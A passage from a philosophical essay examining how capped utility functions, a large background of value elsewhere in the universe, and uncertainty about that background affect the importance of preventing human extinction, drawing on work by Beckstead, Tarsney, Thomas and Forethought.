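Some philosophers accept that distant lives matter and use them to argue that human extinction matters little. Beckstead calls this the Aliens Objection. The universe probably contains many other civilizations at every time when humans might exist, so if there is a limit to how much additional lives can improve each period, future generations of humans can add almost nothing. Beckstead replies that the argument would also change the moral significance of ordinary acts, such as having children or distributing condoms. Altruists would also have reason to spend heavily on finding out how large the universe is. However, at least on the exponential curve, they could rank their altruistic options without knowing its size, unless that size was correlated with their chances of success.

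A more modest reply is that not every violation of separability is absurd. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of a view on which inequality is bad between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. On that view, the welfare of a child's neighbours can affect whether it is better to have the child, which is not implausible in the way that consulting Egyptologists is. Beckstead and Thomas also accept that modest violations may be acceptable, and direct their objection at dramatic ones.

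The size of the violations depends on the scale of the cap. Beckstead suggests that someone who adopts a ceiling could treat the value of each period of history as independent of the others in almost all cases, abandoning this only when the total is enormous. A rule that works well in ordinary cases is still useful even if it fails in extreme ones. If k is 10^30 lives, for example, the existence of five trillion happy aliens changes the loss from extinction by less than one part in 10^17 under V/(V + k).

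But such a high ceiling rules out very few long shots. With k at 10^30, the same curve favours a one in 10^20 chance of creating 10^30 happy lives over creating a billion for certain. Beckstead acknowledges that a very large upper bound leaves many of the problems of recklessness unsolved.

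## When a large background makes the curve almost straight

A theory with a low cap can still rank options almost as an uncapped theory does if the universe already contains a great deal of good that no choice can affect. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses this reasoning to claim that a cap on the whole universe's value has almost no practical effect. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* repeats the point for a capped version of total utilitarianism. Neither essay works out how short a stretch of the curve must be before it is almost straight. The condition below, which is derived here rather than taken from published work, shows that their general claim is true of some capped curves and false of others.

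### How straight is straight enough

Let B be all the good that exists whatever we do, which now includes human history so far, and let F still be the good that exists only if humanity survives. A straight-line estimate of the utility that survival adds is F × u′(B), where u′(B) is the slope of the curve at B. The true gain, u(B + F) − u(B), is smaller because the slope falls between B and B + F.

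The ratio −u″/u′, which economists call absolute risk aversion, measures how fast the slope falls as a proportion of itself. If it is 1% per trillion lives, a trillion more lives make the curve about 1% less steep. Over a stretch of length F, the slope therefore falls by a proportion of roughly F × (−u″(B)/u′(B)), and the curve is almost straight when

F × (−u″(B)/u′(B)) is far below 1.

The straight-line estimate is then too high by about half that proportion. On some curves the ratio increases with V, so the condition must hold all the way from B to B + F.

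On V/(V + k), the ratio −u″/u′ is 2/(V + k), so 2F must be far below B + k. The exact comparison is

true gain ÷ straight-line estimate = (B + k)/(B + F + k).

When k is small, this is about 0.99 if B is 100 times F, and about 0.5 if B equals F. A very large k would have the same effect as a very large B, but a large B has that effect even when the cap is low.

On the exponential curve, 1 − exp(−V/k), the ratio −u″/u′ is 1/k everywhere. The true gain from survival divided by the straight-line estimate is k(1 − exp(−F/k))/F, which does not depend on the background B. With k at 10^10 and F at 10^17, the true gain is one ten-millionth of the estimate, whether the rest of the universe is empty or holds 10^100 happy lives.

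When V is much larger than k, doubling the total on V/(V + k) cuts the slope to about a quarter, but adding 1% hardly changes the slope. The larger the total, the more lives make up that 1%, so more lives can be added while the curve stays almost straight. On the exponential curve, however, every additional k lives cut the slope by 63%, no matter how many lives there are already.

No background makes tanh, the example in *Beyond Existential Risk*, almost straight either. The next table shows the true gain as a fraction of the straight-line estimate when the scale k equals F. The last row uses the S-shaped cumulative curve of a normal distribution with its centre at a world of value 0 and a standard deviation of k.

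| Curve | No background | B = 10F | B = 100F |
|---|---|---|---|
| V/(V + k) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 − exp(−V/k) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| tanh(V/k) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The result depends on how the curve approaches its ceiling. If the remaining gap shrinks like 1/V or 1/V², a large enough background makes the curve almost straight. If the gap shrinks exponentially, a larger background eventually makes no difference, and if it shrinks faster still, a larger background makes the bend worse. The assumption that utility is bounded does not by itself favour any of these shapes. One independent argument supports the exponential curve, which is the only bounded curve on which a known background never changes the ranking of gambles. Someone persuaded by that argument has no reason to expect a background of distant civilizations to restore the priority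 of human survival.

*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a person with a capped theory would still care much more about losses than about gains. But this is true only where the curve still bends noticeably. On an almost straight stretch, losses count only slightly more than equal gains. For example, on V/(V + k) with a small k and B at 100 times F, losing F counts only about 2% more than gaining F.

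### Average welfare in a crowded universe

The published theorems on large backgrounds concern theories that depend on average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman with sketching the argument informally in a 2014 blog post. Average utilitarianism seems to make the number of future people almost irrelevant, because once they outnumber everyone else, adding more of them barely moves the average. But suppose that N beings exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of 0, and that n future people would each have welfare w. They would raise the average from 0 to

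w × n/(n + N).

This has the same form as V/(V + k), with the number of future people, n, in place of V and the background population, N, in place of k. While n is small compared with N, doubling n almost doubles what future people add. The curve flattens only once they outnumber the background. If the background includes hundreds of millions of years of animals, the future population would have to be very large for that to happen.

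Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result. If the background has N people with average welfare c, adding n people with average welfare a changes the overall average by n(a − c)/(n + N). When N is much larger than any group we might add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the options rank by n(a − c). Critical-level utilitarianism, on which each person adds their welfare minus a fixed critical level, gives the same ranking when the critical level is c. If c is 0, the theory is total utilitarianism.

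They show that if the critical-level theory ranks one population above another, average utilitarianism does too once the background is large enough. As the background grows, the two theories also agree, as closely as anyone likes, on how large one difference in value is compared with another. Expected value depends on these comparisons, so the agreement extends to gambles.

For average utilitarianism, they also give a formula for how large a background is enough. Suppose that ten billion people have welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create 100 billion people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average is 2 if we raise the ten billion and about 1.45 if we create the new people, so raising is better. According to the formula, a background of 4.3 billion beings with average welfare 0 is enough to make creating the new people better.

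The theorems also cover variable-value theories such as Ng's, even though the population-size factor in Ng's formula levels off exponentially. A very large background pushes this factor to its upper limit, so the ranking of options depends on average welfare, and differences in average welfare become proportional to n(a − c) as before. Tarsney and Thomas cannot say in general how large the background must be for these theories, because the size factor might stay almost straight up to an arbitrarily large population.

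They find that many egalitarian theories similarly converge with prioritarianism. An exception is geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which lists people from worst off to best off and multiplies the welfare of the kth person by β^k, with β below 1. The weights shrink exponentially, so a large background makes the theory more extreme. In one of their examples, many people have welfare 100, and we can add either two people at 99 or one at 98 and one at 1,000. If β is 0.99, a background of 1,150 people is enough for the theory to rank adding the two at 99 as better. The person at 1,000 ranks last, where the weight is so small that 900 extra units of welfare count for less than one unit at the bottom of the list.

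None of the theorems applies to a capped function of total good, such as V/(V + k). For such a function, the condition on −u″/u′ determines whether a large background makes the curve almost straight.

### What survival is worth to an average utilitarian

Tarsney and Thomas ask how much the present generation should give up for a small cut in the probability of existential catastrophe. Their exchange rate is the loss in present people's average lifetime welfare that exactly offsets the cut, divided by the size of the cut. In their worked example, 10^10 present people have an average welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people would have an average of 2. The background average is 0, and the probability of catastrophe is 50%.

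| Background population | Exchange rate under average utilitarianism |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2 |
| 10^13 | about 4,000 |
| 10^20 | about 20 million |

At a rate of 4,000, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth 0.004 units of average welfare, or 0.4% of everything good in present people's lives. At a rate of 20 million, a one-in-a-billion cut is worth 2%. The rates hold only for small changes, because people who gave up more welfare than they have would be left with bad lives.

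With no background, survival raises the average from 1 to 2. A sacrifice by present people barely changes the average unless the catastrophe happens, because if humanity survives, they are a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives. The rate is therefore (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2, no matter how many future people there would be.

With a background of 10^13, present people are only about a thousandth of the population even if the catastrophe happens, so their sacrifice barely lowers the average. The rate rises to about 1,000 × 2/0.5 = 4,000. A larger future would still add nothing, because future people already outnumber the background ten thousand to one.

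With a background of 10^20, future people are a small minority, so they add to the average in proportion to their number. The rate is then about (10^17/10^10) × 2 = 20 million. The critical-level theory gives 20 million whatever the size of the background.

The last calculation no longer depends on the probability of catastrophe. Under a cap on total good, saving a life today could matter mainly if humanity is about to die out, which seemed a serious objection. A very large background removes this objection, at least for average utilitarianism and for V/(V + k), because a life saved today then counts almost equally whether or not humanity survives.

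Tarsney and Thomas add that the same pattern appears when gambles are ranked by expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, rather than by expected average welfare. The two methods can behave quite differently elsewhere, but here both give three cases, in which the result depends on neither population, on the background, or on the future.

All this assumes that future people would be better off than the background average. If most of the background consists of aliens who live better than our descendants would, an average utilitarian has reason to regret human survival. With a large enough background, that regret grows in proportion to the number of descendants.

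### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas start by estimating how many animals have lived on Earth. They assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 10^11 × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10^7 = 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. They deliberately use a low death rate. Most wild animals die young, and a higher rate would give a larger total. The same calculation for vertebrates gives 5 × 10^20, assuming 10^13 were alive at any time over 500 million years. Invertebrates would add more if any of them have welfare.

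Some readers objected that a mouse should not count as much as a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that unequal weights conflict with the ideal of equal consideration, and show that the weights would have to be tiny to matter much. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested counting a mouse as one fiftieth of a person, which would leave the equivalent of about 10^16 people. A harsher discount weights each animal by both its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons. The mammals lived 6.6 × 10^18 years in total, or 6.6 × 10^16 human lifespans of a century. A person has about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as a mouse, and dividing by that number leaves about 2 × 10^13, which Tarsney and Thomas round down to the 10^13 in the table.

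A stricter view might exclude animals. About 10^11 humans lived in the past, roughly ten times as many as are alive now. If we put only these past humans in the background and keep the example's other figures, the exchange rate is about 42. That is 21 times the rate with no background, but it would not make human survival an overriding concern.

Earth's past is small compared with the largest possible futures, so only a background beyond our reach could match them. The accessible universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, and the observable universe contains about 400 billion. The lack of any detectable positive curvature implies that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part, and so at least 154 times larger than the part we could ever reach, with no known upper limit. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be out of reach.

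This argument works however large civilizations become. If every region as large as our accessible universe held one civilization like our future one, B would be at least 153 times F, whether F is 10^17 lives or 10^52. On the curve V/(V + k), the true gain from our survival would then be at least 99% of the straight-line estimate. But Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilizations entirely speculative, and are much less confident in it than in the figure for past mammals.

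### Counting beings or counting good

Under average utilitarianism, a background of beings whose lives are neither good nor bad is as effective as any other. The 10^20 beings in the exchange-rate example have an average welfare of 0, yet they raise the rate by a factor of ten million. Under a cap on total good, they would add nothing to B.

Estimates of animal numbers therefore support near-linearity much more strongly for averages than for capped totals. Suppose an average past mammal's life contained a thousandth as much good as a long, happy human life. The 6.6 × 10^17 mammals would then add 6.6 × 10^14 to B, less than a hundredth of the value of an Earth-only future of 10^17 lives. V/(V + k) would remain far from straight over the range at stake. The average may also be slightly negative, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible if welfare consists of pleasure and pain, in which case the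 animals would move the world down the curve.

A background much smaller than F can still greatly change the exchange rate on V/(V + k). The next table uses the earlier case, in which a project cuts a 10% risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, k is 10^10, and F is 10^17. B is the total background good, measured in long happy lives.

| B | Part of the scale that extinction forfeits | Present lives the risk cut is worth |
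|---|---|---|
| 10^10 (human history alone) | 0.5 | 20 million |
| 10^12 | 0.01 | 1 billion |
| 10^15 | 10^−5 | 1 trillion |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^−8 | 15 trillion |
| 10^19 | 10^−11 | 10 trillion |

Without a cap, the answer is 10 trillion. With a cap, if each mammal counts for a thousandth of a human life, it is about 650 billion, more than 30,000 times the figure for human history alone. When B is comparable to F, the capped theory values the risk reduction even more than the uncapped one does, because the bend in the curve mainly reduces the value of lives saved today in worlds where humanity survives. On the exponential curve, every figure in the last column would be 10 million.

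Under V/(V + k), the background must contain at least about an eighth as much good as the future at stake to restore the uncapped answer. Earth's past probably doesn't contain that much, so the claim that a capped total is linear in practice depends mostly on happy civilizations that nobody has observed. All these figures depend on treating B as known.

### The long shots come back

A background that restores the importance of a large future also restores much of what the cap was supposed to prevent. Suppose we can either create a billion happy lives for certain or take a chance of creating some larger number. On the curve V/(V + k), with human history as the only background and k at 10^10, we should refuse the gamble if the chance is below about 1 in 21, whatever the prize. With B at 10^19, we should sometimes accept a chance as small as one in ten billion. The theory is still not reckless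 in the strict sense, but its protection begins at chances so small that it would rarely affect a real decision. On the exponential curve, the threshold stays at about 1 in 10 for any background.

Average and variable-value theories similarly lose some of their appeal, which comes partly from avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10^20 beings already exist with an average welfare of 0. Adding ten billion people at welfare 100 raises the average by about 10^−8, while adding ten trillion at welfare 1 raises it by about 10^−7. On these theories, it is therefore better to add the larger group, whose lives are barely good, a result Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition.

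A background population with high average welfare causes the opposite problem. If the background average is 50, adding a hundred million people at welfare 10 lowers the average more than adding a million people at welfare −10, so average utilitarianism implies that adding the miserable lives is better. Tarsney and Thomas find both kinds of result nearly as hard to accept as the conclusions these theories were meant to avoid. An additive theory implies one of the original conclusions, but average utilitarianism implies both new ones, depending on who else exists.

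Other agents could also exploit a theory that responds to the background. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could get us to act almost exactly like total utilitarians by creating a vast number of small animals with bland lives and sending us proof. Tarsney and Thomas do not treat this as a weighty objection, because nearly every kind of agent can be exploited somehow. Exploiting someone who caps total good would take more resources, since the Andromedans would have to create beings whose lives contained a lot of good.

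### Larger ratios, smaller stakes

As the background B grows from 10^10 to 10^19 on V/(V + k), the value of the risk cut rises from 20 million present lives to 10 trillion, while the share of the scale lost in an extinction falls from one half to about one part in 100 billion. Under the cap, a larger background makes extinction more important relative to other harms but less important in absolute terms.

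The absolute size makes no difference to someone whose only aim is to maximize the capped total, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves all choices unchanged. But most people also recognize reasons that do not come from the total good, such as promises, loyalty to their families and self-interest.

Suppose that keeping a certain promise has a fixed weight of 10^−10 on the same scale. With human history as the only background, a life saved today adds 2.5 × 10^−11, so the promise weighs as much as four lives, and it would be right to break it to save five. With B at 10^19, extinction subtracts only 10^−11, so the promise weighs ten times as much as the survival of humanity.

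Nobody should accept that conclusion, and the most direct way to avoid it is to set the promise's weight relative to present lives. If the promise always weighs as much as four of them, its weight shrinks along with theirs as the background grows, and human survival becomes more important relative to the promise. This has a drawback similar to one Beckstead objected to, because the existence of distant aliens must then make promises, families and personal interests matter less on the common scale.

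The same choice affects the version of the model that left benefits to present people outside the cap. In that version, each life saved today had the fixed weight it would have if human history were the only background. If it keeps that weight when B is 10^19, the entire future adds less to the case against extinction than one present life does. The risk cut is then worth 800,000 present lives, entirely because extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. If the weight is instead set by the slope of the curve at B, the risk cut is again worth about 10 trillion. People who divide their belief between capped and uncapped theories need a similar exchange rate between the theories.

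In an infinite universe, the absolute stakes could vanish. If infinitely many happy lives exist elsewhere, and bad lives do not offset them, a capped total of all good is already at its ceiling, and no choice can change it. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average and similar theories could instead apply the limiting theory directly to the finite part of the universe that we can affect. The limiting theory would then hold exactly rather than approximately. They caution that the critical level depends on the average welfare of the infinite population, which is hard to define.

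## When we do not know how much value exists elsewhere

On the curve V/(V + k), a large amount of value elsewhere can make human survival matter almost as much as it would without a cap. But nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains, and this uncertainty has two opposing effects. It can lead us to act as if the universe were almost empty, and it can also make a sharply bent curve behave like a straight line.

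### Small universes dominate

Under expected utility theory, we weight each hypothesis about the background by its probability times the utility our choice would add if the hypothesis were true. Let k be 10^10 and the future at stake, F, be 10^17 lives. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that nothing else of value exists, and that otherwise the background, B, contains 10^20 lives.

- If the universe is otherwise empty, human survival adds almost 1 to utility. Multiplied by one in a million, that is 10^−6.
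- If the background holds 10^20 lives, survival adds about k × F/B², or 10^−13.

The empty case therefore outweighs the full one by about ten million to one, although it is a million times less likely.

The curve is also strongly concave again. If we were certain that the 10^20 background lives existed, a future of 10^17 lives would be worth about ten million times as much as a future of 10^10. With a one-in-a-million chance that they don't exist, it is worth only twice as much, because in an otherwise empty universe the first 10^10 lives already provide half the maximum utility.

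Human history is part of the background, so the emptiest realistic case has B at 10^10 rather than 0. The next table uses that figure for the earlier project, which cuts a 10% risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If there is background value beyond human history, B is 10^20.

| Chance that human history is the only background | Present lives the risk cut is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 trillion |
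| 10^−18 | 3 trillion |
| 10^−15 | 4 billion |
| 10^−6 | 20 million |
| 1 | 20 million |

Such tiny doubts matter because they raise the value of saving a life today even more than they raise the value of the future. One more life adds about 10^−30 to utility when B is 10^20, but 2.5 × 10^−11 if human history is the only background and humanity then dies out. We would keep at least half of the uncapped ten trillion only if we put the chance of a nearly empty universe below about 4 in 10^19.

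Spreading our belief over many possible sizes of B hardly helps. Suppose B is at least 10^10 and equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from there up to some enormous limit. The reduction in risk is then worth about 36 million present lives, however high the limit is.

Unlikely hypotheses can control our decisions even when utility has a cap, which is supposed to prevent this. On a scale from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can add at most a millionth to expected utility, but that can still decide what we should do if the likely hypotheses leave almost nothing to gain. Suppose utility is 1 − 1/X, where X is the number of happy lives, and our best physics implies that X is vast. Our choices will then depend on far-fetched theories in which X is small and we can raise it, such as the theory that we live in a small simulation and the galaxies we see are fake.

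Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point with a case they call "Lingering doubt", in which utopians' ancestors may have falsified the historical records. To put numbers on it with the same curve, we can assume that the past contained 10^20 good lives if the records are true. If they are false, which has a probability of one in a million, the total is only 10^10. Helping one person only if the records are false is then as good as giving the same help to 25 trillion people only if the records are true.

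### How wide uncertainty can straighten a curve

Consider the most sharply bent curve possible, on which utility is 0 if the total good is below 10^20 lives and 1 otherwise. If we knew B, the amount of good that exists elsewhere, human survival would either raise utility from 0 to 1 or leave it unchanged. Suppose instead that B is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2 × 10^20. Adding x lives then raises utility only if B falls short of the threshold by x or less, which has a probability of x/(2 × 10^20). A future of 10^17 lives adds 0.0005 to expected utility, and a future ten times as large adds ten times as much. Expected utility therefore increases linearly with the number of lives added, even though utility is a step function.

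For this to work, B must be able to fall on either side of the place where the curve rises steeply. V/(V + k) is steepest where the total is 0, and if the background contains only good things, it cannot be lower than that. With B again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2 × 10^20, the expected gain from adding x lives is about

k × ln(1 + x/k) ÷ (2 × 10^20).

Under uncertainty, the value of a future grows logarithmically with the number of lives in it. A future of 10^17 lives is worth 23 times as much as a future of 10^10, whereas it would be worth ten million times as much if value grew linearly.

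The result changes if suffering elsewhere can outweigh the good. The total value V can then be negative, so we need a utility curve that covers negative totals, such as the S-shaped V/(|V| + k), which runs from −1 to 1. If B is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10^20 and 10^20, each additional life has almost the same chance of moving the total from just below zero to just above it. Expected utility therefore rises almost in a straight line with the number of lives, and the risk cut is again worth ten trillion present lives.

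On the exponential curve, as before, an independent background changes nothing, and the risk cut is still worth 10 million present lives.

### Gambles that every increasing curve must accept

The results so far have depended on the shape of the utility function. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney shows that wide uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere constrains every increasing utility function.

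Suppose an act has an equal chance of saving two lives and of causing one death. If nothing else of value existed, a cautious person could reasonably refuse it. Now suppose the world also contains an uncertain amount of background value, B, and consider any level of total good. If the act succeeds, it raises the total to that level when B falls short by up to two lives. If the act fails, it drops the total below that level when B reaches it with less than one life to spare. The range of B in which success helps is twice as wide as the range in which failure hurts. So if the probability density of B never changes by more than a factor of two within any stretch of three lives, the act makes the world more likely to reach any given level of total good, which means it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

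Any increasing utility function must then favour the act. We can calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility gained in reaching each level of total good by the probability of reaching it, then adding up the results. Because the function is increasing, every gain is positive, even if the ceiling is very low. An option that is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach some, therefore has higher expected utility, provided the expected utilities are finite.

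The argument requires that the probability of extremely good and extremely bad backgrounds not fall too quickly. A Laplace distribution just meets this requirement, because its density falls by the same proportion with each further life. A normal distribution falls too quickly, because the proportion keeps growing. The bad extreme matters because if B could not be below zero, saving ten people for certain would guarantee a total of at least ten, and no gamble could match that guarantee.

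Tarsney considers two gambles, each with a 50% chance of causing one death. In both, the background value follows a Laplace distribution, with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed to break even in expected lives | Chance of success needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

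Stochastic dominance is almost as demanding as expected value theory when the prize is smaller, but it leaves much more room to refuse when the prize is larger.

Stochastic dominance leaves even more choices open when the prize is astronomical. Suppose we can either save s lives for certain or take a small chance of securing a vast future. Tarsney finds that the gamble can dominate only if its chance of success is above roughly s divided by the interquartile range of B, the value that exists elsewhere. This range is the width of the middle half of B's distribution. If s is 10 and the range is a billion lives, the minimum chance is about one in 100 million. Raising the prize from 10^52 lives to infinity barely lowers this minimum.

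Whether stochastic dominance requires us to take a long shot can depend on how small the probability is. If we can either save 100 lives or reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, the reduction probably dominates once the interquartile range of our uncertainty about value elsewhere is well above 10^11 lives. If the reduction is only 10^−30, that range would have to be around 10^32 lives for the reduction to dominate. The expected gain is still 10^22 lives, but stochastic dominance may allow us to save the 100.

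Tarsney thinks the interquartile range of our uncertainty about the universe is at least on the order of 10^9 lives, and perhaps much larger. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers existential risk by one in ten billion, while spending it on bednets saves 2.5 lives. With a Laplace background and a 90% chance that humanity survives anyway, the AI safety donation dominates if the interquartile range is above about 30 billion lives. That is about 30 times Tarsney's minimum, but small compared with the number of animals that have lived on Earth.

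This is consistent with the earlier result that someone with an exponential curve and a very small k should prefer bednets. With a Laplace background that wide, such a curve gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity, so the options cannot be ranked. An exponential curve gives finite expected utilities only if k is larger than about 0.7 times the interquartile range, and AI safety then has the higher expected utility as well.

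Economists have found the same effect with money. According to *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020), people with plausible levels of background risk, such as from their investments or health, cannot be averse to small gambles if they respect stochastic dominance and take their background risk into account. Yet people often reject such gambles. Perhaps they consider each gamble in isolation, which would be a mistake if all they care about is their total wealth.

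Tarsney uses a story to explain how ignorance about distant galaxies could require someone to take a risk here, absurd as that may still seem. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands. Choosing the 100 years no longer guarantees a total of at least 100, and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching that total or any other. Methuselah should therefore gamble. A utilitarian who is unsure how much good the universe contains is in the same position.

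The reply makes the role of uncertainty less mysterious, but it is still odd that Methuselah must gamble only because he does not know what is in the box. If he could look inside before choosing, either choice would be reasonable again, whatever number he found. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument relies on the same pattern.

Tarsney goes further and suggests that an option is rationally permissible whenever no alternative stochastically dominates it. On that view, nobody needs a utility curve to justify refusing an extreme long shot. Someone who keeps a capped curve can accept the dominance results and use the curve to decide the remaining cases.

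### Which effect is stronger

Tarsney gives several reasons to think that our uncertainty is wide enough, with enough probability on extreme values, for the dominance results to apply. One concerns the size of the universe. Tarsney follows the cosmologist Mihran Vardanyan and colleagues in starting from the assumption that every degree of positive curvature is equally likely. If the universe is finite, the probability that its volume exceeds a given figure then falls by a factor of only 4.6 each time the figure rises tenfold. Estimates of the number of inhabited planets are also extremely uncertain, and we know almost nothing about whether the average life elsewhere is good or bad. As long as both are possible, the total value elsewhere could be enormously positive or enormously negative.

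However, a large universe may still be nearly empty. Nobody has observed another civilization, and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet could be low enough to offset a very large number of planets. A probability below one in a million that we are alone would be hard to defend, and 4 in 10^19 would be much harder. The possibility that we are alone puts some probability on total values near zero, where V/(|V| + k) is steepest.

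How concentrated it is depends largely on the animals in Earth's past. Tarsney thinks we can say very little about their average welfare, including whether it was positive. If the average welfare of the 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals estimated earlier is equally likely to lie anywhere between minus and plus a thousandth of a long, happy human life, their total welfare is between −6.6 × 10^14 and 6.6 × 10^14 such lives. The next table applies the S-shaped curve, with k at 10^10, to several states of belief.

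| Belief about the background | Present lives the risk cut is worth |
|---|---|
| Human history alone | 20 million |
| Past mammals, with total welfare spread evenly over the range above | 660 billion |
| The same, with a 10% chance that mammals have no welfare and only human history counts | 380 million |
| Total spread evenly between −10^20 and 10^20 | 10 trillion |
| The same, with a 1% chance of human history alone | 24 million |

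If we are sure that mammals have welfare, uncertainty about how much they have greatly increases the value of reducing existential risk, even if no life exists beyond Earth. A modest chance that only human history counts removes most of this increase. With this utility function, the possibility that the universe contains little value therefore usually determines most of the result, unless we are extremely confident that the background value is either large or uncertain over a wide range.

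When we are uncertain about the background, the number of present lives that a risk cut is worth is a weighted average of the numbers for each possible background, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. On this curve, that number is at least 10 million for any background that contains at least as much good as bad. A 0.01-point cut through AI safety costs as much as saving 2.5 million people with bednets, so AI safety is more cost-effective for all of these backgrounds, whether or not the galaxies are full. Bednets would be more cost-effective only if suffering elsewhere almost exactly cancelled the good in our future. A life saved today would then probably fall on the steepest part of the curve, and the risk cut could be worth as little as 1.1 million lives. The results for costlier projects are more sensitive to the background. The same cut through surveys of large asteroids would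 cost as much as saving 5 billion people with bednets, so surveys are more cost-effective than bednets in the second row of the table but not in the third.

Smoothing also requires the background to be independent of what our choice achieves, and it may not be. The welfare of past animals and the value of a future full of digital minds both depend on which kinds of mind are conscious, so if consciousness is rare, both could be close to zero. Tarsney also acknowledges that if the universe is infinite, it is unclear how far the dominance results carry over, since that depends on how we compare infinite worlds.

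### Choosing together with distant civilizations

All these calculations count only what our own decision causes, as causal decision theory recommends. If the universe is full of civilizations, we can each affect only a tiny part of it, so we give most weight to the possibility that we are alone. But other civilizations may reason the same way. If each neglects its own survival because it is too small to matter in a full universe, together they could lose a large share of all the good there is, repeating the mistake of the million donors who each saved 2,000 people and left humanity to die out.

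Under some rival decision theories, agents should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons in a relevantly similar way. Suppose a full universe contains 1,000 civilizations like ours, each with a future of 10^17 lives at stake, and that neglecting existential risk raises each one's chance of extinction by ten percentage points. If utility is V/(V + k), with k = 10^10, neglect by our civilization alone lowers expected utility by about 10^−14, whereas neglect by all 1,000 destroys a tenth of the total value and lowers utility by about 10^−11.

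That is a thousand times more, but a one-in-a-million chance that we are alone still adds more to the expected loss. If we are alone, neglect would lose us a tenth of half the scale, which contributes 5 × 10^−8 to the expected loss. The loss in the full universe remains small because the nine tenths that survive are already very close to the ceiling.

The comparison reverses if the shared decision determines whether any of the 1,000 civilizations has a future. If they all died out, only their histories would remain, perhaps 10^13 lives in total, and utility would fall by about 0.001. The one-in-a-million chance of being alone contributes 5 × 10^−7 to the expected loss, so the full universe contributes about 2,000 times as much.

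Shared decisions matter more for average utilitarians. Suppose that each civilization's descendants would have good lives but would be far outnumbered by past animals with neutral lives. If every civilization has a tenth fewer descendants, average welfare falls by about a tenth, whether there is one civilization or a million. An average utilitarian who chooses for all of them therefore has no reason to give extra weight to the possibility that there is only one.

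This assumes that most planets with animals also produce civilizations that face similar choices. If animals are common and civilizations are extremely rare, almost all the welfare in the universe is beyond any decision-maker's influence. Even the combined choices of every civilization would then barely change the average, and average utilitarians would again give most weight to the possibility that the universe is nearly empty.

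## Saving the future or improving it, and the weight of bad things

Preventing extinction competes with saving lives today and with improving the long-run future if humanity survives, for example by settling who may claim resources in space or what rights digital minds should have. A cap on value affects the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future because it determines how much more value a future could have than a merely pleasant one.

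Let extinction have value 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve have value 1. If P is the probability of survival and K is the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, the expected value is P × K. Preventing extinction for certain would add (1 − P) × K, while making every surviving future ideal would add P × (1 − K). The first gain is larger exactly when K is greater than P. With a 90% chance of survival:

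- If K is 0.99, preventing extinction could add 0.099, and improving the future could add 0.009.
- If K is 0.01, preventing extinction could add 0.001, and improving the future could add 0.891.

These are the largest possible gains, not necessarily the gains a given budget can buy. But if a pleasant civilization confined to our solar system reaches most of the ceiling, K is close to 1 and nearly all of the possible gain comes from survival.

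A cap on value can reverse the verdict in an example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make future civilization 5% less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so the government is a mistake. The essay uses this example against "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Now suppose the 5% is a loss in the amount of good, V, and value follows V/(V + k), where k is the amount of good at which value reaches half its cap. The government is then the better choice if the surviving civilization would otherwise contain more than about 4.2 times k, because losing 5% of the good would lower value by less than 1%.

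### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines how easily humanity could reach a future nearly as good as the best feasible one, which it defines as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of near-term extinction. A "mostly-great" future has a value above 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "eutopia" has a value above 0.9. Forethought calls these numbers values, but they form a utility function because they are defined by gambles. The essay also allows that a gamble could be better and still be wrong to take.

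Forethought calls a moral view easygoing if, on that view, mostly-great futures are fairly likely even when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. It calls a view fussy if such futures are very unlikely, say below 1%.

Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy for two reasons. First, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, given the number of galaxies within reach. Second, the best uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than nearly all others. The essay also models the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth only about 0.48.

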